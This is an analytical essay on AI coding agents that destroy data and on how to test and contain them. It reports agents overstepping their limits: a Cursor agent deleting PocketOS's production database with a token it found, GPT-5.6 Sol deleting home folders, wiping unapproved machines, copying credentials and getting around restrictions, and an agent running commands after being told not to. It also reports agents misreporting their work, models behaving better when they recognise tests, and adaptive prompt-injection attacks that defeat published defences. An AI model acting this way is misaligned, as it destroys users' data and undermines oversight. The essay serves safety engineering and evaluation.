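OpenAI has tested for one kind of destructive mistake since November 2025. Its Codex models, which write and edit code, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made while they were working. For example, a developer might change a line by hand in a file that the agent is rewriting, and the agent might throw the change away. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing, describes the remedy:

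1. During training, a second model plays the user and makes edits that conflict with the agent's work.
2. The agent earns a reward if it doesn't revert those edits.
3. A separate evaluation measures how well the trained agent preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

OpenAI trained its next two Codex models the same way, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). For GPT-5.3-Codex, it also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

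The evaluation's score runs from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.86 to 0.90 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to a launch analysis by bayesiansapien (2026), *GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with the three models that followed it in July:

| Model | Avoided overwriting the user's data | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
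| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 here instead of 0.90, probably because OpenAI takes its comparison figures from recent snapshots of older models. Differences of one or two hundredths between releases therefore mean little, but Sol's score is five hundredths lower, at 0.83. OpenAI calls this slightly lower, but if the score is the share of runs without an overwrite, the failure rate rose from 12% for GPT-5.5 to 17% for Sol, an increase of about 40%.

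Some of that increase may come from a change in the agent's instructions. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently without those instructions. Sol still matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score, so it must have done the task correctly in a slightly larger share of the runs where it left the user's work alone.

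OpenAI deliberately placed the user's data where the agent was likely to overwrite it, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary work. The test also checks only whether an agent respects somebody's edits in the folder where it is working, while the worst reported incidents involved a remote database and people's home folders. The score treats overwriting a change that exists nowhere else the same as overwriting one that the user could restore.

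### Letting the agent stop

An agent that is unsure about a destructive step could quit the task. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told agents explicitly that they could quit when continuing seemed unsafe. They ran twelve models on risky tasks with simulated tools, and a language model rated each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. The instruction raised the average safety score by 0.4 and lowered the average helpfulness score by 0.03.

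That is a large gain for one added instruction. Plaut, a co-author, also worked on the theorems about asking for help, and quitting is a crude version of that idea. But the tasks were chosen to contain hazards, so quitting was often right. It might reduce helpfulness more in routine work. An average rating also can't show whether the rare, ruinous errors became less frequent.

Quitting is safe only if the agent leaves things in a safe state. In October 2025, the Codex team published *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, its investigation of complaints about its product. Some users had reported that when the model couldn't apply a change to a file, it deleted the file and created it again. This works if the agent finishes, but the file is lost if the agent is interrupted, or loses confidence and quits, after the deletion. Writing the new version before removing the old one would be safer, because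 at least one copy would remain whenever the agent stopped.

Simulations with much higher stakes are less encouraging. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations in which twelve models made decisions that could lead to catastrophe, including the use of weapons of mass destruction. Some agents took the catastrophic action without being induced to, and stronger reasoning often made this more likely. The researchers built the scenarios to set an agent's helpfulness against its harmlessness, so the results show that such choices are possible but not how common they would be. The results match Habdank's finding on the lunar base that higher stakes don't reliably make an agent more careful.

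### Nine seconds at PocketOS

According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records, and it kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

The two most direct accounts come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and from Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Between them, they give this sequence:

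1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account.
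4. The agent sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups disappeared from Railway's dashboard as well. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old.
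6. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.
7. Railway later recovered the missing data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts this two days after the deletion.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much Railway was to blame. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power, and that the backups were lost because Railway stored them on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says customers could create tokens with narrower permissions, but admits that Railway didn't make this option obvious. He also says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies off-site in case of disaster. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still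 hadn't told him whether it could recover anything, so he may not have known about those copies.

Mallett says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model that Cursor was running. Mallett also reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's account the 30 hours were how long PocketOS had waited for an answer from Railway, and its customers were by then working from the old backup. The first mistake matters more because the companies controlled different safeguards. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor supplied some of its instructions, PocketOS stored the token where the agent could find it, and Railway decided what a token could do and how quickly a deletion took effect.

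When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation fits the events, but the model wrote it afterwards and on request, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

The rule that the agent quoted against itself prohibited destructive commands in Git, the version-tracking tool, unless the user had asked for them. A deletion through Railway's API isn't a Git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it. A person would have seen that the rule's purpose did, but an agent that follows only the wording would not. Clearer wording might not be enough. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and a Cursor agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

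The database would have survived if the agent had checked the volume, or if the token had covered only web domains. A delay before deletion would also have saved it. Railway kept volumes deleted through the dashboard for 48 hours, but API deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway knew about this difference, which an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a volume deleted on 13 April.

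Crane also reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for a user to review. Cooper may have meant those tests, but they covered a different agent using a different route to the database.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted home folders

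OpenAI had recorded destructive behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing the model to the public. The company published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, alongside a limited preview for trusted partners, and the full system card on 9 July. OpenAI warned that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, partly because it treated actions as allowed unless they were explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol when it worked as a coding agent, especially on long tasks.

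This warning came partly from a simulation. OpenAI took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its staff and had both models continue them, while another model imitated the tools' responses. The simulation was fairly realistic, since a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time. An automatic monitor rated any misaligned behaviour for severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. OpenAI says the absolute rates were low, and cautions that outside users may differ from its staff.

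In one of the internal cases, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped the programs running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

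Similar reports from outside users followed within days of the release. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos reported the loss of a production database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol had run "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Such tests can wipe a database and fill it with sample data, which is harmless if the database exists only for testing. A third developer, Joey Kudish, also lost files, but had backups and expected to be fine. The AI Incident Database lists articles about Shumer's and Lemos's reports.

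On 16 July, Willison quoted an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened in these circumstances:

- The user had turned on full-access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox, which would have confined it to certain files, and without an automatic review of its actions.
- The model tried to change a setting called HOME in order to define a temporary folder.
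- It then deleted the folder that HOME named, which was the user's real one.

On Macs and Linux computers, the HOME variable holds the location of the user's personal folder, and many programs use it to decide where to put their files. An agent can point HOME at a temporary folder so that a program writes its files there, then delete that folder afterwards. But if the change applied only to an earlier command, HOME points to the real folder again when the agent cleans up. The same command that would have deleted the temporary folder then deletes the user's documents, photographs and projects.

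This explanation fits the best-known incident, since Shumer acknowledged that he had been using full-access mode, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. But a mistake about HOME can't account for the virtual machines, and it probably doesn't account for Lemos's database. OpenAI's wording was more cautious than some of the coverage. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed "most commonly" to "almost always", and Vaughan treats the missing sandbox as common to every reported incident.

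OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, steered users towards safer modes and added safeguards to the surrounding software. By 20 August, it had also made Codex verify the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). The same report says that OpenAI blocked one way that full-access mode could turn on unintentionally, so some users may not have chosen to run without protection. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI trained the model further to avoid destructive behaviour.

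These changes should prevent many repetitions of the HOME mistake, but they don't show whether later models are careful in general. In a GitHub complaint titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger says that GPT-6 Sol did over $10,000 of damage after being told to restart a server. This is one user's account, but if it is accurate, a different mistake caused the damage.

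The next table separates the agent's mistake in each case from the permissions that let it do harm and the means of recovery.

| Case | The agent's mistake | What its access allowed | What could undo the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Deleted a volume without checking what it held | Any action on the whole account, through a token it had found | No official way to undo an API deletion, but Railway recovered the data |
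| Home folders | Confused the real folder with a temporary one | Any change to the user's computer | The user's own backups, if there were any |
| Lemos's database | Ran destructive tests on live data | Erasing a production database | Unknown |
| Virtual machines at OpenAI | Substituted three machines for the ones the user had named | Deleting work on machines the user hadn't approved | Nothing for unsaved work |

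The same mistake could have done much less harm elsewhere. Kudish had backups, so the deletion was only an annoyance, and a wrong guess about PocketOS's volume would have done little damage if the volume had belonged to staging. A test that measured only how often the agent guessed would give the same score however much harm the guesses did.

### Why incident reports don't give a rate

A single well-documented incident can show that a failure is possible and how it happened. The PocketOS accounts are detailed enough for other companies to check their own systems for the same weaknesses. But incident reports can't show how often agents destroy data.

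Suppose people have reported $R$ cases, each case has a probability $f$ of being reported, and agents have done $N$ tasks. The rate is then roughly

$$\frac{R}{fN}.$$

If people report half of all cases and agents have done 100 million tasks, five reports imply a rate of one case per 10 million tasks. If people report only 1% of cases and agents have done a million tasks, the same five reports imply one case per 2,000 tasks, a rate 5,000 times higher.

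Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux said the deletions happened "extremely rarely". OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents run, and the claim may be true, but without a number it doesn't help a company decide whether to run the agent on data it has no other copy of. If the agent deleted data in one of every 10 million tasks, a service that handles 100 million tasks a week would still destroy users' data about ten times a week.

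People are also more likely to report some cases than others. Shumer has a large audience, and his post had 4.5 million views by the time one of the articles in the AI Incident Database appeared. Someone who restores a folder from a backup in five minutes has little reason to write about it, and someone whose agent deleted an old archive may not know yet. So the reports probably miss some dramatic losses and a larger share of minor ones.

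For the same reasons, reports can't establish that one model is more destructive than another. Lemos said that no other model had ever done this to him, but a new and popular model will attract more complaints even if it is no worse. Сизов (2026) writes in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that a few users' claims aren't statistical proof that the model alone was at fault, because many other things can make an AI system misbehave. OpenAI's simulation is better evidence that Sol was worse than GPT-5.5, because it started both models from the same points.

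Collections of incidents can repeat the same few reports. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) says that the deletions affected users globally, but its summary is AI-generated and draws on press coverage of the same few developers. Counting several articles about Shumer's Mac as separate evidence would exaggerate the number of failures.

### Making mistakes reversible

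Engineers can respond by making the environment more forgiving, without trying to make the agent more careful. The arithmetic favours this approach when errors are rare but ruinous. Let $p$ be the chance of a destructive mistake on each task, and $u$ the share of such mistakes that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through $n$ tasks without permanent damage is then

$$(1-pu)^n.$$

If an agent fails on one task in a thousand and no failure can be undone, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without permanent damage. A better model might help somewhat. The rise from 0.86 to 0.90 on OpenAI's test cut failures by about 29%, and the same cut here would raise the chance to 49%. If the company could instead undo 90% of the failures, the chance would rise to 90%, and if it could undo 99%, to 99%. Reaching 99% through the agent's behaviour alone would require cutting its failure rate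 a hundredfold.

A **sandbox** limits what the agent can reach. By default, Codex can edit files only in the current project, which would protect the rest of a home folder. It also has no network access, which would have blocked a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

But people turn sandboxes off when they need to get work done. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, an OpenAI forum user describes switching on full access because the sandboxed agent could create files only by running scripts. About 240 GB of data then disappeared from one of the user's drives. OpenAI also lets Codex ask the user for permission to run a command outside the sandbox if the command has failed inside it, which creates a similar temptation. Some jobs can't be done in a sandbox at all. The file-tidying agent, for example, has to be able to change live files.

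**Delayed deletion** keeps data for a while after someone deletes it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that a script or an agent can no longer wipe out data in a single step. Abdelwahab's general rule is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", and he says that Railway now also delays deleting backups.

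Someone still has to notice the loss before the delay ends. PocketOS's customers noticed almost immediately, but if an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work. The agent may not mention the deletion either, since the agents in Lia and Dipta's study often gave false reports of their work. A delay also works only if it covers every way of deleting the data and the agent can't end it early. An agent as persistent as Sol might do so by finding the setting that empties the bin.

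**Separate backups** can help even if nobody notices the loss quickly, as long as the agent's credentials can't reach them. Crane complained that a copy on the same volume as the original isn't a real backup, which is correct even if Railway held other copies elsewhere. A company can still lose data added since its last backup, but with a nightly copy, PocketOS would have been missing at most a day of bookings instead of three months. Restoring data also doesn't undo what happened while it was missing, such as a customer going home without a car.

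A **staging layer** lets the agent work on what looks like the real system while holding its changes for review. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that does this. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS corrected themselves in eight, and users could review all the changes in every task. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted users less often than the usual setup did, with the same success rate. Eleven tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, and the design protects only files, so it can't hold back a command sent to a remote database.

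### Approval, and harm that nobody can take back

A system can require a person's approval before an action that nobody could undo. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, for example through a text message to the owner. Such a confirmation would have saved PocketOS's database if the person had read the message.

People stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Suppose an agent makes 25,000 requests a year, or about 100 each working day, and 20 of them are dangerous. A person who reads them all carefully and recognises 95% of the dangerous ones will let about one through. If the person gets tired and reads only one in five, about 16 get through. Asking only before permanent actions might reduce the number of requests to five a day, which a person could realistically read. So approval works best when sandboxes and backups have already made most other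 actions harmless.

Developers also don't want an agent to ask too often. One of OpenAI's tests counts unnecessary requests for confirmation as a way of avoiding the task. Another measures whether the agent asks when it should, and Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for a general category. If 0.98 were the chance of asking before each real payment, an agent making 100 payments would have about an 87% chance of making at least one without asking. The test cases may be harder than ordinary payments, but conventional software could require confirmation before every payment without relying on the model.

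Approval can also fail when the person decides correctly. The user at OpenAI had approved deleting three particular machines, and Sol deleted work on three others. To prevent this, the software must tie approval to exact targets and reject any command that names something else. Likewise, permission to delete a temporary folder should specify a fixed location, because a name like HOME can refer to a different location by the time the deletion runs.

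Codex has an automatic reviewer that rejects high-risk actions and, unlike a human reviewer, doesn't get tired. OpenAI found that Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did, which makes them easier for a monitor to detect. But OpenAI also warns that Sol can get around restrictions that block its task, occasionally including important security restrictions. A reviewer is therefore weaker protection than an account without permission to delete.

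Disclosure is the hardest kind of damage to undo. OpenAI classes uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service as a level 3 action, alongside deleting cloud data. A backup may restore deleted data, but it can't undo a disclosure. In another of OpenAI's internal cases, Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to a different machine so that a job could continue. The owner can cancel stolen or misplaced credentials to stop further use, but can't take back anything that someone has already read with them.

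This limits what undoing mistakes can achieve. If 5% of an agent's destructive mistakes are disclosures, the agent that fails once in a thousand tasks would have only a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without a disclosure, even with perfect backups. The company would have to reduce the remaining risk before a message leaves, for example by holding the file-tidying agent's outgoing emails for an hour or by letting it send them only to addresses inside the company.

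## What a test in one environment shows about another

Backups, delays and approval steps reduce the risk to the company's records but don't remove it. To decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, the company has to estimate the agent's failure rate from tests, but an agent that passes every test can still fail in the live system. Failures may be too rare to appear in the tests, the live system may involve different situations, real attackers may try harder than the testers did, and the agent may behave better in a test because it recognises it as one.

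### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose the agent fails independently with probability $p$ on each trial, so that its chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can rule out any failure rate that would make such a record very unlikely. Taking 5% as the cut-off, the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

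After $n$ trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A file-tidying agent with 300 clean runs could therefore still have a failure rate of 1%, and at that rate it would have only a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure.

To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without a failure, the agent needs a failure rate of one in 100,000. Supporting that rate takes 300,000 clean trials, so testing has to be about 300 times as long as the deployment it covers. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or 4.7 million trials if one of them fails. Even at that rate, a large service that takes 100 million actions a day would have 100 failures a day.

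The trials also have to be independent. METR's repeated runs showed that an agent tends to either always succeed or always fail at a given task, so running 300 tasks 1,000 times each provides fewer than 300,000 independent trials, and only 300 if failure depends entirely on the task.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from a limited set of requests by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same request safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000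 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures in a much larger deployment:

1. They take a sample of requests and estimate each one's probability of producing the bad behaviour.
2. They keep the ten highest probabilities.
3. They fit a curve to these and extend it to estimate the highest probability among many more requests.

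The curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of failure ($10^{-6}$) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance ($10^{-4}$), the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, and once more gives 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. So testers who have probably never seen a failure can predict that a deployed model receiving 100,000 requests will get one on which it fails about once in 60 tries.

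Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude models, using up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller check that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

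A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer about recoverable failures. If one failure is fatal, an error that size could mean the agent has a 90% chance of survival instead of the predicted 99%. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployed requests come from the same mix as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

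Later work makes the individual probabilities cheaper to estimate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that, and correct for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the unsafe version's probability, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

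Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 5% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the original. Then 500 samples contain about 25 harmful answers, each of which counts as a thousandth of one, so the estimate is 0.005%. Sampling the original directly would produce about one harmful answer in 20,000. In the researchers' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The method works only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

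Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining a copy of the model to make the event common. They used two small models and simple events, such as a particular word fragment appearing in the output, so that they could calculate the true probability another way. On the smaller model, GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability, with 128 samples per estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, spend more samples on partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure, which avoids the need for a second model.

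The search in any of these methods can miss a way of failing, and the estimate may then be far too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that some estimators' results fall to zero for the rarest events. They found that methods which tend to overestimate do better when underestimating a risk is worse than a false alarm, as it is when errors are permanent.

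Even an accurate estimate of how likely a model is to give a harmful answer may apply only to one wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways, without designing the rewrites as attacks. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

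### When the live system presents different situations

Testers can limit the effect of changed conditions if they know how different the conditions are. Let $T(s)$ be the share of test tasks that involve situation $s$, let $D(s)$ be its share of live tasks, and let $f(s)$ be the agent's failure rate there. If no situation is more than $W$ times as common in deployment as in testing, then

$$\underbrace{\sum_s D(s)f(s)}_{\text{live failure rate}} \;\le\; W\underbrace{\sum_s T(s)f(s)}_{\text{tested failure rate}}.$$

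If the file-tidying agent fails on 0.01% of test tasks and $W$ is 100, its live failure rate is at most 1%. It could be that high. Suppose the agent fails only in shared folders, where it fails on 1% of tasks, and shared folders make up 1% of the test tasks but all of the live ones. Its failure rate is then 0.01% in testing and 1% on the live system.

If all $n$ tests are clean, combining this bound with the rule of three gives a live failure rate of at most about $3W/n$. With $W=100$, the company would need 30 million clean tests to support a rate of one in 100,000.

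An adversary can make $W$ enormous by choosing which situations the agent meets. Suppose one kind of support ticket makes up a millionth of the test tasks, and an attacker sends nothing else. $W$ is then a million, and the bound on the failure rate is 10,000%, which rules out nothing. If a situation never occurs in testing, no finite $W$ covers it, because any multiple of its zero test frequency is still zero. If such situations make up a share $\delta$ of live tasks, the agent might fail on all of them, so the bound becomes $\delta$ plus $W$ times the tested rate. In the earlier example, a $\delta$ of 2% would raise the bound from 1% to 3%.

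The bound applies to how often the agent makes errors, not to whether anyone can undo them. It also assumes that the agent fails at the same rate whenever it is in the same situation, so the description of a situation has to include everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including planted text. Lia and Dipta therefore treat an agent's score without hazards as a ceiling on its performance in the real world.

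### Building tests from real use

The surest way to keep $W$ small is to take the test situations from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled past conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at the rates of misbehaviour after release.

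Across three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI also had prompts chosen to provoke failures, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. Many rates barely changed between releases, though, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

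The largest error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, not a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that realistic tasks aren't enough to test the file-tidying agent if the test tools respond differently from the live ones.

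OpenAI also recommends that tests match the length of real runs, which makes sense given Zhao's evidence that short runs can understate the risk of long ones. After a long-running model caused incidents inside the company, OpenAI paused its use and built tests from the failures. Improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

Sampling from past use has two limits. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. Past conversations also can't contain attacks nobody has invented yet.

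### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Instead of using a fixed list of attacks, an adaptive attacker designs new ones with knowledge of the defence, usually by repeating three steps:

1. Write a batch of possible attacks.
2. Try them on the defended system and score how close each one comes.
3. Use the best ones to write the next batch.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection this way. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The table shows the results of adaptive attacks on these and two other defences.

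| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

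MELON's two figures show why test results should be reported with what the attacker knew. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Attackers who knew about it could write instructions that took effect only in the first run.

Nasr and colleagues held an online competition in which more than 500 people together defeated every defence and scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of the same set. This comparison favours the people, because a success by any one of them counted. But a deployed system also faces many attackers, and only one has to succeed.

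The defences may still have some value despite these results. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took. A defence that made attacks require ten times as much computing power could still have failed 95% of the time. The results also provide little evidence about CaMeL's approach, because none of the 12 defences restricts the agent's actions in the way that CaMeL does.

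A useful test report would describe how much the attackers knew about the defence and whether they could see the model's internals, its confidence scores or only its final answers. It would also give their skill, computing power, number of attempts and hours spent, and show how success rose with effort. Someone should check the successes by hand, because attacks can also fool an automatic grader.

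If the attackers fail, the rule of three applies to the hours they spent trying, as in the earlier estimate of at most one universal jailbreak per 570 hours for Anthropic's final classifier system.

### Tests that the agent recognises

An agent may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.89 means that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 89% of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 for earlier models, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents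 at work.

These scores are approximate. Li and colleagues found that every judging model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a score depends partly on which model wrote the real transcripts. The choice of question changed scores by up to 0.08. A model might also recognise a test when asked but never consider the possibility while working.

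Conventional tests can be much easier to spot. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

Testers often check whether a model's reasoning mentions being in a test, but the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*,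 cite these figures as a reason not to rely on what models mention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns against relying on it, although the model Beam mentioned tests about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use.

Examining a model's internal activity may eventually help show whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal difference between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six open models they studied, but the strength of that signal barely predicted whether a model would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. None of the three kinds of method they used predicted it reliably.

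### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

An agent that recognises a safety test undermines the test only if it behaves differently as a result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that test recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed its internal signal for being in a test. Suppressing the signal may have had other effects on the model, so 8% isn't necessarily its rate in real use.

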